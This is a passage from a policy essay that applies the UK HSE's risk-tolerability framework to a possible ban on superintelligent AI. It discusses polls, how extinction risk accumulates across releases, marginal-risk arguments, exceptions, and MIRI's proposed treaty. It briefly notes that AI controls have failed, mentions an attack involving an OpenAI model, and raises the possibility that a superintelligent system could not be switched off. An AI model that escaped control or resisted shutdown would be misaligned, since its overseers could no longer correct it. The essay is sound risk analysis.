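For systems that could cause extinction, the ground requires both that nobody can be confident in the controls and that the risk is high. The first condition is met. No developer has described a measure that independent experts trust to contain a system much more capable than the people overseeing it, and existing measures have failed on weaker systems. Whether the second is met depends on the disputed estimates. A precautionary regulator would assume the risk is high and consider the ground met until a developer shows otherwise, while one who first wanted proof of a high risk would have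 to call it undecided.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Many people are worried about AI. In an AP-NORC poll of American adults published in October 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), published the same month, reported a study in which over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

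People answer differently when they can choose something milder than a ban. When Quinnipiac University asked Americans about the development of powerful AI systems, 30% wanted to pause it until someone could assess the systems' safety, 47% wanted to slow it for the same purpose, 14% wanted to continue at the current pace, and 5% wanted to speed up. These figures come from an Arabic news report, elbalad.news' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

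These results don't necessarily conflict. "Powerful AI systems" could include the next version of a chatbot, whereas superintelligence means something far beyond that. A person might want slower progress on powerful AI systems and none on superintelligence. But a supporter of a ban can't add the 47% to the 30% and claim that 77% of Americans agree with them.

Questions about extinction are just as sensitive to wording. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% said they were concerned that future AI systems might threaten human survival. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, 33% said there was a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. People can reasonably be concerned about a risk without thinking it high. In the second poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw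 a high risk of extinction. More people overall saw a high risk of hacking (73%) or of the elimination of many jobs (65%).

Some poll results suggest that the public may not want a ban. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% thought it important that the United States keep competing with China on AI. The ABC poll found that 57% considered AI bad for society, but Americans were evenly split on whether it was good or bad for them personally.

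### Whether regulation could allay these concerns

HSE's test is whether anything short of a ban would reassure people, and the polls mostly suggest that something might. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making AI companies comply with independent safety standards. Even the 30% who wanted a pause chose one that would end once someone had assessed the systems' safety. These respondents seem to want AI that somebody has checked, which a strict licensing system would offer.

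On the other hand, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. That matters because public doubt about whether operators will always follow the controls can be enough to satisfy this ground, and the incidents of 2026 would give people good reason for such doubt. Independent inspectors could make up for some of the distrust, as they do in nuclear power, but only if people trusted them.

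No poll can settle the matter, because HSE wants democratic processes to establish what society thinks. Poll respondents answer in a few seconds and don't have to give up anything for their opinion. Someone who tells a pollster they oppose superintelligence might change their mind after hearing that it could cure their illness, or become more opposed after reading about the Hugging Face attack. Above all, polls record how worried people are now, when binding rules hardly exist, so they can't show that people would stay worried under strict rules.

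These polls are also American, and HSE was writing about British society. Häggström cites a 2025 Time article reporting that the British public wanted stricter AI rules than its government did, but that doesn't show the public wanted a ban either.

A process that met HSE's standard might resemble the public consultation HSE relied on when it barred young people from some kinds of lead work. The government could publish a plan for licensing advanced AI, with independent tests and powers to stop a project, and ask whether people would accept AI development on those terms. If most responses rejected even this plan, and Parliament debated them and voted for a ban, that would be strong evidence that regulation could not allay the concerns. An election fought on the issue could also provide strong evidence of this.

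Nothing like this has happened in the United States, where most of the leading companies are based. Data centres for AI were a prominent issue in some races before the midterm elections of November 2026, but a vote against a local data centre doesn't show what the voter thinks about extinction risk. The elected president, Donald Trump, opposes slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage. After Mills's report, Representative Greg Casar said that the public deserved to hear from the worried employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to delay action until the next year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Both were demanding a democratic decision, which Congress has not yet made.

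Congress might also choose regulation instead of a ban. The law Amodei proposes would let a regulator block the release of a model it considered too dangerous. If Congress passed this law and people were satisfied, that would be evidence that regulation can allay their concerns.

HSE's public acceptance ground for judging a risk unacceptable is therefore not met. Most Americans are worried about AI, but no democratic process has found that they reject the risk regardless of safeguards, and no government has yet tried the strict regulation that might reassure them.

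## What counts as the activity, and what a ban would cover

HSE's framework is used to judge whether the risk from an activity is tolerable, so the result depends on what counts as the activity. An AI company might want a regulator to judge one new model at a time, while a supporter of a ban would want it to judge the whole attempt to build superintelligence. If each new model had a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing extinction, and five companies each released four models a year, the combined risk would be about 1 in 1,000 a year.

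| What the regulator judges | Yearly risk of extinction | Compared with HSE's individual limit |
|---|---|---|
| One release | 1 in 20,000 | Half |
| One company's releases | About 1 in 5,000 | Twice |
| All five companies' releases | About 1 in 1,000 | Ten times |

The models are equally dangerous in every row, but only the single release passes.

### How much HSE counts together

When HSE applies its limit on accidents that kill many people, it assesses a "single major industrial activity" as a whole. Its examples are a cross-country pipeline, a railway line that carries dangerous goods, and all the chemical units that one company controls at one site. A company with ten chlorine tanks at one site must therefore meet the limit for all ten combined.

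In its guidance on ALARP, HSE tells companies to consider the "full picture" and not to look at hazards in isolation, over a single period, or location by location. It also assesses the risk to a hypothetical worker whose hours it fixes in advance. Otherwise, an employer could shorten each person's exposure by regularly replacing workers, without making the work any safer.

One company's whole programme is therefore a more natural choice of activity than a single release. The programme also includes training and testing, which matters because OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

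It is less clear that HSE would count the whole industry together. Its chemical example covers only one company's site. According to ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, operators of neighbouring nuclear sites have to consider the risks their sites pose to each other, but each operator's legal duty covers only its own undertaking. HSE once set a limit for a whole programme of reactors but had dropped it by 1992.

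Those rules are for companies, but when HSE prepares new regulations, it can look beyond a single undertaking and consider the effect on society. It makes sense to judge a company's compliance by its own programme, and to judge the case for a ban by the whole attempt to build superintelligence, since that is what the ban would stop.

### Thirty-five releases

Häggström warns against applying a limit on extinction risk to each release separately. Suppose a 2% risk is acceptable, as Aaronson believes. If Altman may take that risk with GPT-5, he may presumably take it again with GPT-6 and GPT-7, and his competitors may take it with new versions of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Häggström says that after a few dozen such releases, humanity would more likely than not be extinct.

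The chance of surviving n releases is 0.98ⁿ. It is 50.3% after 34 releases, 49.3% after 35 and about 13% after 100. (Aaronson meant his 2% to cover AI development as a whole, so this is a problem only for people who borrow his number and use it repeatedly.)

The calculation assumes that each release still has a 2% risk after all the earlier ones have done no harm. The risk could add up more slowly. If the only danger were a 2% chance that all the models shared a flaw that would be fatal at the first release, surviving that release would rule out the flaw, and the total risk would stay at 2%. But companies keep making their models more capable, and a flaw might become fatal only above a certain level of capability. In that case, surviving earlier releases is only weak evidence that the next one is safe.

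In nuclear regulation, past approvals can count when an operator builds the same reactor several times. ONR may let the operator use the previous plant as a template without reopening all the old safety arguments, provided that the overall risk is low. A new AI model differs from the last one, and those differences are the reason to release it.

A regulator could fix the problem with a stricter limit for each release. To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, each could have a risk of at most about 1 in 1,700. But this works only if the regulator knows how many releases there will be. It would be better to limit the total, as Campos and colleagues propose, and let each release use up part of it. The regulator would then have to decide which companies get to use the total, because a reckless company that released early could leave nothing for a safer one.

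### Why a threshold can allow each act but not both

A version of this problem arises in moral philosophy. Moral absolutists hold that some acts, such as intentionally killing an innocent person, are wrong whatever the consequences. They then have to say what someone should do when unsure whether an act is of that kind. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, who may or may not be doing it on purpose.

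An absolutist could set a threshold and allow the shot if the chance that the skier is innocent is at most, say, 5%. Suppose there are two such skiers on different slopes, each with a 4% chance of innocence. The absolutist may shoot either one but not both, because the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 7.8%, which is above the threshold.

The upper boundary can produce the same result. If the limit is 2%, two releases with a 1.5% risk each are acceptable separately, but their combined risk is almost 3%.

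It is hard to avoid this problem by moving the threshold. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that theories which give some reasons infinitely greater weight than others risk becoming irrelevant, absurdly demanding, or paradoxical in this way. A boundary that applied only when extinction was certain would be irrelevant to AI, and one that applied to any chance of extinction would forbid even crossing the street. A threshold between these can allow each of two acts but forbid doing both. Giving risk a finite weight has the advantage of avoiding this paradox. If the benefits of each of two releases outweigh its risk, and neither release affects the other, then their combined benefits outweigh their combined risk.

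In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) reply that moral constraints protect individuals, not groups. Each skier has a claim not to be shot on weak evidence. If the evidence against each is strong enough, nobody has a complaint about the two shots together, so the absolutist may fire both.

This reply works for the skiers, and for ten factories in ten different towns. If each factory gives its own neighbours a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying each year, nobody's risk exceeds 1 in 10,000, however many towns have a factory. But the reply does not help AI companies, because every release that could cause extinction endangers the same eight billion people. If 35 releases each carry a 2% risk, together they expose every person to a 51% chance of being killed. Someone who cares only about individual claims therefore has to combine the risks from all the releases.

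HSE's individual limit works in the same way, since it caps the risk to each person. The consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) also has a principle of this kind, under which operators must ensure that no individual bears "an unacceptable risk of harm".

Another option is to apply the threshold to a whole course of action, but the answer then depends on when that course starts and ends. With a yearly limit, for example, a company that had used up its allowance in December could wait until January. HSE's warning about slices of time applies here, and a regulator would probably need a longer-term limit as well as a yearly one.

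### Risks that a rival would create anyway

Even if a regulator adds up the releases, a developer can argue that its own model makes almost no difference, because rivals would build something similar anyway. This argument concerns marginal risk, the risk a system adds to a chosen baseline.

The argument is reasonable if the baseline is something people already have. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers models that anyone can download, says that a model adds minimal risk if it only copies abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. It recommends lighter checks for models well below the frontier and the most intensive checks for those that exceed it. But it warns that comparing models at release does not establish how much harm one could cause later.

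Some companies apply the idea to their most advanced models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allows "marginal risk increases relative to competitors" to justify deployment. The paper marked down the company's definition of risk tolerance for this reason.

A baseline that moves with the industry is dangerous because small increases accumulate. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, and Raman and colleagues warn that comparing new models with existing ones could let the total risk grow exponentially. If each new model is 10% riskier than the one before, starting from 1 in 10,000 a year, the risk exceeds 1 in 1,000 after 25 increases and 1 in 100 after 49.

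The argument is weaker still if the baseline is a system that rivals have not built yet. Suppose three companies can each build superintelligence, and there is a 10% chance of extinction if any of them does. Each can truthfully say that stopping would change nothing, because the other two would continue. Their marginal risks add up to zero, but everyone on Earth faces a 10% risk. If each company's system instead carries an independent 10% risk, the claim is false, because two companies create a 19% risk and a third raises it to 27%.

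HSE's limit concerns the risk people bear. A company whose chemical plant gave its neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year therefore could not defend the plant by pointing out that another firm wanted the site.

HSE lets companies ignore some of what other people do in response to their decisions. If a railway operator raises its fares, for example, some passengers may drive instead, which is more dangerous. HSE does not expect the operator to take this into account, because the operator controls the fares but not the other things that affect how people travel. HSE says the Government may properly consider it. By the same reasoning, a careful AI developer that stops work is not responsible for what its rivals do next, but it also cannot use them as an excuse for continuing. A government designing a ban must consider what the rivals would do.

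In paragraph 100 of *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE says it examines whether reducing one risk would increase another. Banning one solvent, for example, may lead people to use a more hazardous one. If the increased risk comes from the same hazard, HSE deducts it from the benefit. A ventilation system that blows fumes out of a workshop protects the workers, but HSE counts less benefit if the public then breathes the fumes.

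A ban that binds only careful developers could be like the solvent ban. Suppose a careful company has a 60% chance of building superintelligence first, with a 5% risk of extinction if it does. Otherwise a careless company builds it, with a 20% risk. The total risk is 11%. Banning only the careful company raises it to 20%. If both are banned but there is a 10% chance that someone else builds superintelligence in secret, with a 30% risk of extinction if they do, the total falls to 3%. If that chance is 50%, the total is 15%, which is higher than with no ban. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much a ban's effect depends on enforcement.

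MIRI's paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that the United States might gain only about six months by pausing alone before the nearest Chinese company caught up. It also suggests that if the two countries agreed to pause but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

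Paragraph 100 is about choosing between ways to reduce a risk. It gives a government good reason to reject a ban that covers only some developers, but the careful company's project, with its 5% risk, is still in the top region and so is not tolerable.

### What "ruled out" allows

HSE rules out an activity in the top region unless modifying it can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons for keeping it. A company that wanted to build superintelligence could add safeguards to its original plan, or it could instead build a system that only designs medicines, which might keep many of the benefits. The regulator would find the narrower system easier to approve because it would not have to trust controls on a system far more capable than its overseers.

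Under HSE's paragraph 122, the modification has to bring the risk into a lower region, so making the activity somewhat safer is not enough. Someone also has to judge whether the modification has worked. *Silent Revision* (2026), which tracks changes to AI companies' safety frameworks, describes a developer that changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", which requires the developer to validate measures that reduce the risk to a moderate level or lower. *Silent Revision* counts the change as a weakening, although HSE's rule has much the same form. The new rule is weaker than HSE's mainly because the developer judges its own measures.

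The phrase "exceptional reasons" is harder to interpret because paragraph 122 does not define it. In paragraph 149, HSE gives the example of emergency services, which may have to do work that would fall in the intolerable region "for a short period of time" while saving life. A fire crew can enter a burning building because the danger already exists, they will be inside only briefly, and going in lets them rescue people.

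Nuclear regulators also make allowances for old plants. ONR expects new plants to meet a numerical target, the basic safety level, which roughly marks the upper boundary, but an existing plant above that level does not automatically have to close. HSE explains that an old plant may remain more dangerous than a similar new one even after its risks have been reduced as far as reasonably practicable, because adding equipment later costs more, may be dangerous in itself, and may bring little benefit if the plant has only a few years left. ONR says that, under its tolerability policy, it examines an operator's ALARP arguments in more detail when the risk is high, especially in the intolerable region.

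ONR also accepts temporary increases in risk from essential work, such as maintenance and decommissioning, if the operator monitors and controls them. This is sensible because an old nuclear plant still contains radioactive material after it shuts down. Someone has to remove that material, and the work may be more dangerous for a while than leaving it in place.

Superintelligence would count as a new plant, so this leniency does not apply to it. The case for leniency is stronger for today's models, because people already rely on them and the ones anyone can download are practically impossible to withdraw.

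### Whether another danger could justify an exception

A very large benefit cannot be enough to count as an exceptional reason, because otherwise anyone who expected superintelligence to make the world rich could claim the exception. Averting another catastrophe is a better candidate, since it would reduce the same people's risk of death.

The AI would at least have to remove more risk than it added. HSE applies this test to scaffold fans, the platforms that catch falling objects before they hit people below. Putting up the fans puts the scaffolders at risk. If that risk, even when properly controlled, is greater than the risk to passers-by, the fans should not go up.

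Suppose engineered pandemics have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing everyone, and AI could halve that chance. An AI system that added a 1 in 1,000 risk would fail the test, but one that added 1 in 5,000 would pass, even though its risk is twice HSE's individual limit. An exception of this kind could therefore allow a system that the boundary forbids.

But a fire crew responds to a known fire, whereas Aaronson makes the more general point that AI may help avert other threats. A developer relying on the exception would need to explain which threat its system would avert, how, and why vaccines or a narrower AI system would not be enough.

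An arms race is a harder case. If a rival were about to build a system with a 20% risk of extinction, and building one with a 10% risk would prevent this, going first would halve the danger to everyone. HSE also accepts that what is tolerable may differ in peace and war. However, both sides can make this argument about each other, and if both get an exception, the result is the race each said it was worried about. Fire crews do not usually have this problem because they do not cause the fires they fight. Going first also helps only if it stops the rival, which might require using the new system to control other countries.

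MIRI's researchers admit that world leaders might eventually have to weigh the risk that a covert project would build superintelligence despite an agreement banning it against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves.

A government could keep the exception narrow by limiting it to a specific danger that already exists, and by requiring evidence that the system would reduce the total risk and that no safer option would work. The developer should not make this decision, because it would have an obvious interest in finding the circumstances exceptional. The exception should also end when the danger does, but it may be impossible to switch off a superintelligent system, which would be much more capable than humans. A fire crew can leave the building when the fire is out, so even a good reason for building such a system would fit HSE's emergency example badly.

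### What a prohibition would cover

MIRI's researchers have proposed a detailed treaty to ban superintelligence. It would start with the United States and China, which would lead a coalition and try to bring in nearly every other country. Its main limits would be on the number of operations, or basic calculations, that computers perform while training a model.

| Activity | Status under the treaty |
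|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed |
| Research towards more capable general AI, or that would undermine verification | Forbidden |
| Keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, together | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
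| Using existing AI models | Allowed |
| Building self-driving cars and other safe systems for specific purposes | Allowed, within the training limits |

H100s are AI chips made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would need continuing physical access to the monitored facilities, at least at first.

The treaty would forbid much more than building superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using both, but nobody could train another model on that scale. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defends such a low limit by arguing that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

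A limit on AI training works like HSE's exposure limits for chemicals. HSE often cannot tell how likely a given exposure is to make someone ill, so it limits the exposure instead of limiting the risk directly. Where it can identify a level that causes no observed harm, it sets the limit below that level to allow for gaps in the data. But an exposure limit still lets factories use the chemical, whereas the treaty would stop all training above its limit, even of a harmless model.

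The ban would extend to research on better training methods, because MIRI's researchers think a limit on training would fail unless countries restricted this research too. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. If this continued, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations a little over four years from now could be as capable as one that needs 10²⁶ today. Some advances are much larger. The researchers cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the number by a factor of about seven. If methods kept improving, ordinary home computers might eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous.

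A single research paper probably has far less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction. The research belongs in the top region only if the regulator judges the whole attempt to build superintelligence as one activity, and many of the researchers would not have that aim. HSE does sometimes apply a rule to cases that are fairly safe individually. For example, if good practice requires a guard on a machine, HSE expects one however briefly someone uses the machine. But a guard costs much less than a worldwide restriction on research.

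The treaty may also be too weak in some respects. It would let countries keep their existing chips, so a country that broke the agreement might be able to build superintelligence before others could stop it. MIRI's researchers accept this risk to keep current AI available. They would enforce the treaty with diplomacy and sanctions at first, then possibly by disrupting a forbidden project in other ways. If this included military action, a government following HSE's paragraph 100 would have to count the risk of war against the ban.

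The restrictions would last until the dangers were under control, possibly for decades. The conditions for lifting them might include a several-year record of solving alignment problems, expert agreement that the methods would work for superintelligence, and a single project under global monitoring. Superintelligence could then leave the top region after a modification, as HSE's framework allows, but someone would still have to decide when the evidence was good enough.

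If superintelligence is intolerable, the framework directly supports a ban on building it. It does not directly support bans on training another DeepSeek-R1 or on research that might make training cheaper, because these activities could be tolerable on their own. Such bans are better understood as safeguards that make the main ban work. ALARP would apply to them, so a government could refuse a safeguard whose burden was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The government would therefore count the lost benefits of ordinary AI when deciding how wide the ban should be, even though it would not count the benefits of superintelligence when deciding whether to ban it.
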